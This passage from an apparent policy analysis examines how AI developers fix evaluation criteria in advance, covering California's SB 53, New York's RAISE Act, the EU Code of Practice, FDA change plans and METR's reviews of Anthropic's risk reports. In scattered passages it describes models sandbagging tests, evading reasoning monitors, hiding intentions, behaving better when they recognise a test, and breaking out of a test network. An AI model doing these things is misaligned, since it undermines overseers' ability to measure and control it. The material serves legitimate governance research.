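Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the STREAM standard. The reports were among the most detailed available, but none gave concrete conditions under which the developer's conclusions would have been wrong. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. It appeared after the reports, so the developers could not have followed it. However, stating what would have changed your mind is a basic part of scientific testing, and the developers could have done it without a new standard.

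Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts took a harder version of one test. A developer that can choose its comparison after seeing the results can make the same score look like modest progress or expert ability.

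Some developers set cut-offs beforehand, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity tests. Bowen and colleagues also credit Anthropic with reporting whether earlier Claude models had crossed specific limits, a practice they recommend as a minimum for other companies.

Such tests can become less informative once models pass them. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

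Testers call a test saturated when models score so highly that testers learn little from it. A saturated test can still be useful, because it shows that the developer can't rule out the danger by that method. But a developer that hasn't decided beforehand what to do next must choose new evidence when it already has a finished model and a reason to release it.

Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability were mostly saturated for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their opinion is useful because they know the work and have used the model. But even if they had been a random sample of a large workforce, a result of 0 out of 16 would be compatible with up to about 17 percent of the workforce thinking that it could. They also worked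 for the company that wanted to release the model. Anthropic could have pre-registered the survey by fixing the question, the participants and the number of "yes" answers that would count as crossing the threshold. Without such a number, readers can't tell whether two or three "yes" answers would have changed anything.

Anthropic had no formal cybersecurity threshold to pre-register. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed the company's testing as an "ongoing assessment without formal threshold". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier policy had put off setting a threshold, and that the February 2026 version dropped the cybersecurity category.

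Company frameworks are often too vague to serve as pre-registration. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (July 2025), only xAI had specified the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities, and it had not settled which scores would trigger a response. By August, xAI's framework contained numerical limits, but the company then released models that exceeded one of them.

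*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. A company that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 percent, so the field's immaturity explains only part of the low scores. The scores cover only what companies had written, not what they did.

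Few if any tests for dangerous capabilities seem to be publicly pre-registered. Carro and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has described using pre-registration in its work. This may improve the tests, but outsiders can't compare a plan with its results unless they see both.

Developers have gone a little further with predictions. McCaslin and colleagues say that OpenAI's o3 report and Anthropic's Claude 4 report both give some indication of how long the developer expected its models to remain below a threshold. Readers can later use such forecasts to judge the developer's foresight, but the forecasts concern future models and do not commit the developer to an interpretation of the current model's results.

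### Declaring assumptions and sharing thresholds

A developer could follow the Kestrel plan perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion if the plan's assumptions were false. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches catastrophic risks from AI, identify three assumptions behind tests of an existing model. The developer must have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm, chosen tests that any dangerous model would pass, and got the model to perform at its full ability.

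They think these assumptions may be defensible when the threat is human misuse. In Kestrel's case, security experts know roughly how criminals attack hospitals, and the developer can give its engineers better access to the model than any criminal would have. The assumptions are much harder to defend if the model might act against its developer's wishes, because it could find a method no human had considered or deliberately do badly on the test.

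Tests that aim to give early warning about future models need further assumptions. A developer who plans to stop when a model shows some weaker ability is assuming that this ability will appear before the dangerous one, and early enough for the developer to notice. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify this assumption with confidence, because a single improvement in training could produce both abilities at once.

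They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions for experts to review, and halt development when the justification is inadequate. They also believe several of the assumptions can't currently be justified, so a strict version of this rule could stop much of the work on the most advanced models. People who oppose a halt can still accept the case for disclosure. For Kestrel, a declared assumption that "a model at the threshold would solve 60 percent of these tasks" would give outside experts something specific to challenge before the result was known.

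Declared assumptions can still be false. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which proposes a similar case for the validity of an assessment, warns that completing a checklist is not enough. It calls for independent assessment when the consequences are severe, people dispute the assumptions, or an institution's incentives could undermine a credible review. All three conditions commonly apply to tests for dangerous capabilities.

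A developer could also pre-register a lenient threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, with a shared way of measuring them, so that companies can't compete by choosing easier ones. Google currently defines its cybersecurity threshold partly by the additional harm a model could cause, while OpenAI defines its own by what the model can do. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold.

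For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they would compare thresholds by estimating expected harm:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose, to use invented figures, that criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected harm is $40 million a year. If a model raises attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, expected harm rises to $90 million, so the model adds $50 million a year. Companies with different definitions could then agree on how much additional harm should trigger stronger safeguards.

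This approach makes disagreements clearer, but it also gives a biased developer more numbers to adjust. If an attack has several stages, its overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. With five stages, the attack succeeds about 8 percent of the time if each stage has a 60 percent chance, and about 3 percent of the time if each has a 50 percent chance. A developer could therefore more than halve the estimated risk by making each stage look slightly harder, so it would have to commit to these estimates, as well as the final limit, before the test.

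The evidence for the inputs is also weak. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They describe their other cybersecurity figures as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. For automated AI research, they would look for a clear break in the trend of AI progress. For now, their method seems more useful for comparing developers' assumptions than for setting binding limits.

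### Is the science too immature for fixed scores?

Critics of fixed cut-offs can point out that experts don't know which scores indicate danger. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency about its 2026 draft guidance, acknowledges that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Anthropic found preset capability levels much more ambiguous in practice than it had expected. A developer that must follow a badly chosen cut-off may hold back a harmless model or, worse, release a dangerous one because it scored one point too low.

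This is a good argument against treating a single score as the boundary between safe and dangerous, but a much weaker one against committing to anything in advance. A developer that doesn't know what a score of 12 means before the test may not know afterwards either, and by then it will have a reason to prefer one interpretation.

Ranges can express this uncertainty. The Kestrel plan has a middle range in which the developer admits it doesn't know and must collect more evidence. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60 percent on an easy test is strong evidence that a model lacks a capability, while a higher score is only weak evidence that it has the capability and leads to further testing. This suits tests like Anthropic's quick biology tests, where the developer learns more when a model fails than when it passes.

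Such conditions are also easier to write for weaker models. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers behind the leading companies, lets a developer treat its model as safe from catastrophic risk if it meets several conditions. The model must be less capable in general than, for instance, the leading models of early 2024, score well below those models and human experts on tests of dangerous abilities that take little effort to run, and have had no special training on chemical or biological data. Companies at the frontier have no stronger model to compare with, so their conditions are harder to write.

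If a cut-off or task proves faulty, the developer can amend the plan openly. It should publish the fault, the score and the result under the original rule, then run a repaired test.

Written predictions are useful when nobody can justify even a range. Before the test, each member of the safety team could write down the score they expect and what they would conclude from a much higher one. If they all expected Kestrel to solve about 5 tasks and it solves 14, they can't plausibly claim afterwards that they always knew the tasks were easy. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends testing smaller models to forecast how a larger one will perform, which would give the team a better basis for its predictions.

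A prediction does not bind anyone, so a developer could be badly wrong and release the model anyway. A recorded prediction is still better than no commitment, because it preserves what people thought before they saw the result. When the potential harm is severe, though, a developer that can only offer predictions should probably also commit to a cautious default, such as adding stronger safeguards whenever the result surprises its own experts.

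### Judgments that nobody can settle in advance

One such judgment is whether the developer has thought of every serious threat. The developer can commit to consulting certain experts, but it can't list dangers that none of them has imagined. During testing, Kestrel might break out of the mock network and reach the developer's own systems. A plan about hospitals would have no score for that, but the developer should still take it into account.

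New kinds of ability are also hard to plan for. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may gain a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, even if it does no better on existing tests. Experts then have to decide whether the new ability changes the risk.

The developer can commit in advance to an amount of elicitation, but it cannot know then whether that amount will be enough. If an engineer doubles Kestrel's score on the last day of the four weeks, four weeks was probably too short, and stopping there would follow the plan but defeat its purpose. The plan could require an extension whenever scores are still rising quickly, though someone would still have to judge when the improvement had really stopped. Judging whether a model is deliberately underperforming is even harder, because a model that successfully hid its abilities would also score low.

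Finally, test scores can't determine how much risk is worth accepting for a model's benefits. A hospital, for example, might use Kestrel to find weaknesses in its own network before criminals do. A developer can commit in advance to a maximum risk, but choosing that maximum depends on values as well as evidence.

For all these judgments, a plan can still specify who will make them and by what date, and require each person to write down a view before hearing the others. It can also limit the direction in which unplanned judgment may change the result. Kestrel's developer could let its experts block a release that the scores would allow, but let them approve one that the scores would block only through the chief executive's published exception. An expert who notices an unexpected danger could then act on it at once, while anyone who finds an unexpected reason for reassurance would have to defend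 it in public.

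## What must AI developers and deployers write down before they act?

No law on the most capable AI models requires a developer to write a plan as detailed as the one for Kestrel. California and New York require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but developers choose their own thresholds and can change them. The European Union also expects developers to explain why they consider each model safe enough to release. The closest legal equivalent to pre-registration covers medical devices, where a US regulator can approve the tests for a future software update before the manufacturer makes the update.

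### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the law is meant to work. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own safeguards, but they must disclose evidence that the state can check. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write better rules.

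The main provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include how it defines thresholds for catastrophic risk, and how it reviews test results and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer doesn't have to make the thresholds numerical or tie any result to a particular action.

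The developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model. The report, which can be a system card, must summarise the developer's risk assessments, their results, the role of any outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The developer does not have to explain why it found the remaining risk acceptable, so it could describe its tests accurately without revealing what persuaded it to launch. For risks from internal use, it sends a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

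If the developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define the term. The 30-day delay is a more serious weakness. Suppose the developer in the hacking example raised its limit from 60 to 75 percent on 1 June and released the model on 2 June. Its justification would not be due until 1 July, when its staff would already know how the launch had gone. Executives used a similar delay to backdate their stock options, and the practice fell sharply once they had only two business days to report a grant.

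A developer that breaches any of these duties faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. The penalty also applies to a developer that fails to follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once the company includes it in that document. Gallagher doubts that $1 million will deter a company like OpenAI, which was worth $730 billion when she wrote. She is probably right about the money, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could do it more harm by damaging its reputation.

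SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Someone who has rationalised unconsciously would probably meet the good faith requirement, so the reasonableness requirement matters more. The defence covers only statements, so if OpenAI misread its own rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, it might escape a penalty for claiming to have complied but still face one for failing to comply.

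Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore recover the redacted passages. The rule does not cover drafts or committee notes, which would often be better evidence of how the developer reached its decision.

### New York's RAISE Act

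New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, on the New York State Senate's website, copies much of SB 53 almost word for word, including the 30-day deadline for justifying a change.

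New York's law could be stricter than California's in a few ways. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of its approach. This gives New York a better basis for objecting to a vague framework. In New York, a developer also needs a new state office's agreement to report on internal risks less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set any reasonable schedule by writing to the state. New York's maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.

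Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a model in New York. The statement covers matters such as who owns the company and whom officials should contact, but contains no safety reasoning. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration had opened by mid-November and the Attorney General was setting up a team to enforce the law.

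### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

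A company that signs must describe and justify how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It normally does so by defining measurable capability tiers for each risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also allow a safety margin. METR's example framework, drawn mainly from this chapter, includes a section on when the developer expects to reach higher tiers.

Before putting a model on the European market, the company must also write a model report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, states foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and describes how the company made the decision. SB 53 contains no equivalent. Stating the conditions in advance is especially valuable because the company will then find it harder to explain away evidence that they have arisen.

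The report goes to the Commission's AI Office, and the public usually sees a summary at most. The company normally has to provide the full report by the time of release. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 business days longer, but it must then send an interim report that includes its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office so receives those reasons at about the time of release, before anyone can know how the release turned out.

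The Code has no penalties of its own, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times the Californian maximum for a single violation.

Under the Code, a company still writes its own criteria and may revise them if it explains why. A report submitted on time also does not prove that the justification influenced the decision.

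### One policy for practice and another for the law

A company that is legally bound to follow its own framework still decides which document counts as the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal purposes and kept their existing policy as a voluntary one.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. It sets out capability tiers and the company's approach to safeguards, and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy remained its "voluntary safety policy". Gallagher calls the compliance document "significantly thinner" because it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

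The difference mattered as early as February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. That commitment was in the voluntary policy, so SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify the change. Anthropic published its reasons anyway, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead, and GovAI largely agreed. If the commitment had been in the compliance document, Anthropic could still have dropped it by amending that document, but it would have had to keep the commitment until then.

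The voluntary policy also contains most of what an outsider would need to check Anthropic's reasoning, including the commitment to publish risk reports. GovAI knew of no other leading developer that explained its decisions in such a structured way. However, the legal document covers cyberattacks, while the February revision of the voluntary policy removed its references to them. A compliance document can therefore cover more risks than a voluntary policy but commit the developer to less on each.

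OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, follows the same pattern. The company designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and Europe. When it announced the document, OpenAI called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The two documents describe some dangers in nearly identical terms but attach different consequences to them. Under the Preparedness Framework, a Critical rating in cybersecurity requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under the governance framework, the same hacking ability puts a model in Tier 3, which triggers no specific action. OpenAI promises not to deploy any model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but it does not define those levels, so the decision to deploy still depends largely on its judgment.

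OpenAI's governance framework adds a useful commitment to document why the company considers a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that justification might fail, as the European Code requires. OpenAI does not promise to publish this document, although it says it will publish details of its assessments when a model launches.

Companies have some good reasons for keeping two documents. Laws define catastrophic risk in particular ways and cover only models above a certain size, and a company may want its own policy to go further. Companies might also promise less if every voluntary promise became legally binding. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53's flexibility is a strength because AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to define the best standards. She answers that companies should not write those standards either, and points to accounting, where an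 independent board sets the rules for public companies.

Gallagher has the better argument about incentives. Under SB 53, a developer gains no legal advantage by promising more than the minimum, but the Attorney General can enforce every additional promise. Careful lawyers would therefore move the firmest commitments into the voluntary policy, even if everyone involved intended to keep them.

### The complaint about missing risk tiers

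Even the thinner document can cause trouble for a company that does not visibly follow it. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full model in July or Astra in September. The governance framework describes four categories of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

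Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had been free to choose its rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through". OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation, and that the governance framework explained how its practices met particular legal requirements. This reply explains how the documents relate, but not why the system cards contained no tiers.

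OpenAI could make a stronger defence based on the wording. It promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and never explicitly promised to publish each model's tier. It also called its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory and set out no tiers for that category, so it had none to report. In cybersecurity, readers already knew that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, which means almost the same as Tier 3.

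But OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept a risk, and SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its assessments under the framework and their results. If OpenAI assigned tiers to these models, it seems to have left out an important result. If it did not, it should explain why assigning them was inappropriate or impracticable.

The omission matters most for loss of control because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk, according to the Midas Project. A Tier 2 model can, among other things, reliably evade detection, including by people or software monitoring its written reasoning. OpenAI had disclosed that Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when testers told it to. "Sometimes" may fall short of "reliably", so Astra may have belonged in Tier 1. OpenAI published the evidence without its conclusion, and a conclusion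 it gives only after a complaint will be harder to trust than one published at launch.

If a court agreed with the Midas Project and counted each release as one violation, the penalty could reach $3 million. A court might decide either point differently, and the law does not let the Midas Project bring the case itself.

California may soon leave companies less choice over the standards they must meet. Recommendations announced in November 2026 in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They are not yet law. Under common standards, companies would gain less from filing a thin document, because writing less would no longer lower the legal minimum.

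### Writing down why a rule does not apply

Outsiders often can't see when a developer claims an exception to a rule, so a duty to record these claims can matter even more than a duty to record test results. The EU AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk, including sorting job applications and deciding who can borrow money. A provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, can claim that its system falls within one of these uses but is not high-risk. Article 6 requires the provider to record that claim.

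To make this claim, the provider must show that the system poses no significant risk of harm. It might do only a narrow procedural task, for example, or prepare material for a decision that a person then makes. Software that puts every applicant's CV into the same format could qualify. The exception never covers systems that profile people, such as software that profiles applicants to predict who will perform well.

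The provider must document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into use, and give the document to a national regulator on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Act's original text required the entry to identify the exception and summarise the grounds for claiming it. This would let outsiders see many claims that companies could otherwise keep private.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws that would have removed that visibility by dropping registration for these systems and keeping only the internal document. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, restored registration in their May 2026 agreement. They also postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, which gives providers more time before they must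 defend their exception claims.

If a regulator disagrees with an assessment, it can order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. The Act also allows fines if a provider misclassified its system in order to avoid those requirements. This test depends on motive, so it could be difficult to apply. A provider that sincerely believed its own rationalisation might avoid that fine, but it would still have to correct the classification and could face a penalty if it refused.

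US federal agencies follow a different procedure, set out in an April 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21. It applies to high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must carry out checks that include testing it and assessing its effects.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a check only after making a written determination about that system and its context. The officer must find that carrying out the check would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably obstruct critical work. For example, a veterans' hospital might want to start using a tool for detecting a dangerous new infection before testing is finished. The officer would have to explain why waiting was riskier than using a partly tested tool. The agency reports its waivers to the White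 House budget office and publishes a summary. An agency that neither completes the checks nor obtains a waiver must stop using the system, but the memorandum sets no fine.

An official who asks for a waiver has to admit that the rule applies. This is more transparent than deciding that the system was never high-impact, and the limited grounds for a waiver leave less room for convenient reasons. xAI's framework allowed a similar exception for releases with large benefits, but the company did not invoke it when its coding model exceeded the limit on dishonesty.

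### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Medical device manufacturers in the United States normally need a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a significant change to a product. This requirement is awkward for AI software, which a manufacturer may want to retrain every few months. Since December 2022, the law has therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan when it reviews the device.

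In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers for a plan that describes each change, explains how they will make and test it, and assesses its benefits and risks. The test method includes acceptance criteria. If the new version meets them, the manufacturer can release it without another application; otherwise, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. The plan is optional, but manufacturers without one face the ordinary review.

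Suppose a company sells software that looks for lung tumours in scans. Its FDA-approved plan allows it to update the software by retraining it on new scans, provided the new version finds at least 92 percent of tumours in a fixed set of images without more false alarms. The next version finds 91 percent. Even if the company is right that a few images were unusually difficult, it cannot release the update on that basis alone. It has to improve the software or persuade the FDA to accept a different standard.

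The FDA also reviews the criteria before it approves the plan, so the company can't just choose a target of 60 percent. If the company changes the device outside the plan and sells it without the required review, the FDA can treat the device as unlawful and seek remedies such as seizure or a court order. The public normally sees only a summary of the full plan that the FDA reviews.

This method works well for tumour detection because the product has a narrow purpose and doctors can establish the right answers. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and nobody has agreed on which scores would show that it is safe. AI developers could still use such plans for modest updates to models they have already assessed. For instance, Google could have specified in advance which performance gains would require it to publish a new evaluation of Deep Think.

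### Which duties fix the reasons first?

Only some of these duties require someone to commit to reasons before making a decision. Committing to criteria before seeing the results is even more demanding.

| Duty | Reasons fixed before the decision? | Criteria fixed before the results? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No. The developer reports its tests by the time of release but need not give its reasons for going ahead | Only partly. The developer publishes thresholds but can change them and explain later |
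| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in a justification that the company must write before release | Partly. The company defines tiers in advance but can revise them |
| Article 6 of the EU AI Act | Yes, for the claim that a system is not high-risk | Partly. The Act sets the conditions, but the provider applies them to a system it already wants to sell |
| Federal waivers | Yes, in a written determination | Partly. The memorandum limits the grounds, but the officer may already know how the system performs |
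| FDA change plans | Yes, for changes covered by the plan | Yes. The FDA approves the acceptance criteria before the manufacturer tests the update |

California and New York could improve their laws by requiring developers to publish and justify any change that relaxes a threshold before relying on it for a release. The states wouldn't have to settle what counts as a dangerous score, and developers could still strengthen their safeguards immediately to fix an urgent security problem.

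## Who can check the reasoning, and what does keeping records cost?

The laws on advanced AI mostly let outsiders see a developer's rules and test results, but not the discussion that led from one to the other. A reviewer who could read that discussion could often tell an earlier reason from a later one. But people suing the company could read it too, which gives its lawyers a reason to recommend writing less.

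### What a reviewer needs to see

In the earlier hacking example, the final memo could not show why the developer had raised its limit, but the drafts might. If the developer had written in a draft before the test that the tasks were too easy, it had that reason before it knew the result. It would be more suspicious if the early drafts justified the change by citing a competitor's launch and the argument about easy tasks appeared only in the fourth version.

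Dates are most useful when they are recorded for the work as well as the documents. The reviewer would want to know when someone first looked for faults in the tasks, and whether they also examined the tasks the model had failed.

Objections and rejected options are useful because the responses to them show whether anyone took the alternatives seriously. If the team worked out the downsides of a month's delay and explained why it decided against one, it was probably treating delay as a real possibility. If it considered only launching, the analysis was unlikely to change the decision.

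All of this is easier to get before the decision. A reviewer who is present early can ask the team what it would conclude from a high score and from a low one, then watch what the team does, while a reviewer who arrives afterwards depends on the records the company kept. Early review may also improve the decision, since people reason more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to justify their conclusions.

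### What outside reviewers changed in Anthropic's reports

The fullest public record of this kind of review comes from METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports. In the first of these, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. METR describes how it checked this claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

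METR received the full draft on 20 August 2025, about three months after Claude Opus 4 went on sale. It also saw an internal review and the evidence Anthropic had used earlier to rule out one of its capability thresholds. It asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers. This is a good way to check whether a company's account matches what its staff believe, but METR managed only one interview before publishing. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

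Anthropic had said in one of the written answers that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could teach a model to hide bad intentions from people who read that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR agreed with the main conclusion.

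In 2026 METR reviewed two reports that covered Claude Opus 4.6. For one of them, the subject of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received a draft on 11 February and sent its criticisms two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report on 3 March, which led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. METR still thought the model might recognise some tests as tests and behave better because of it. It also found little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own.

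The other review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, examined the survey of 16 staff described earlier. Anthropic's statement that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher was not quite accurate. Five had first given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and four then gave the reassuring answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted the response as a "no".

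The most reassuring answer the survey offered was that the chance was below 50 percent, so an answer from someone who put it at 40 percent would have counted as evidence of safety. The survey also asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have led people to give lower answers.

The five may well have misunderstood the question. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. But some of the other 11 could also have misunderstood the question, and Anthropic did not follow up with them in the same way. The Kestrel plan guards against the same mistake by having reviewers check every task, including those the model failed. Anthropic had disclosed the five follow-ups in its system card, but the miscounted answer became known only through its correspondence with METR.

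In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR relied partly on its own tests and on the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research since its release. Without this later evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. METR's agreement therefore shows that the model was probably safe, but not that Anthropic's report gave good enough grounds for saying so. Anthropic was in a similar position to the newspaper that found a good reason for dismissing an employee only after the dismissal.

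Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it. Its only redaction was to have METR rephrase one minor issue. METR could tell people throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

### Reviewers inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

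Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much broader right than redacting only a fixed list of sensitive categories. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable aim. METR described the gaps in a table, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

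*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report from August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to two, an important detail that access to the private version revealed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

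That review still came after the event. METR published its response 12 weeks after the report, which the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) dates to 14 August. The team inside Anthropic could follow future decisions as staff make them, which would be a bigger change than access to more documents.

Outsiders have examined some models before release. METR lists pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 among its work, and METR (2025) assessed the risk from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. A company can learn from these evaluations that its model is more dangerous than it thought, but they are less useful for learning why the company decided to launch.

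METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed, but METR reported that they had no editorial control.

In the White House Accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, one of the signatories, said in October that it was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

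| Arrangement | What the outsiders examine | Do they see the reasoning before the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluations | Mainly the model | Not necessarily, though their results can inform the decision |
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Draft or finished reports and some internal evidence | No, the models were already in use |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Internal models and private evidence about controls | No, the companies were already using the models |
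| METR's team inside Anthropic | Internal tools and systems | Possibly, for decisions made after it arrived |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Probably depends on what each company agrees with its auditor | Not yet clear |

Critics doubt that these arrangements are much of a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will, and that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but METR, unlike those supervisors, has no legal powers.

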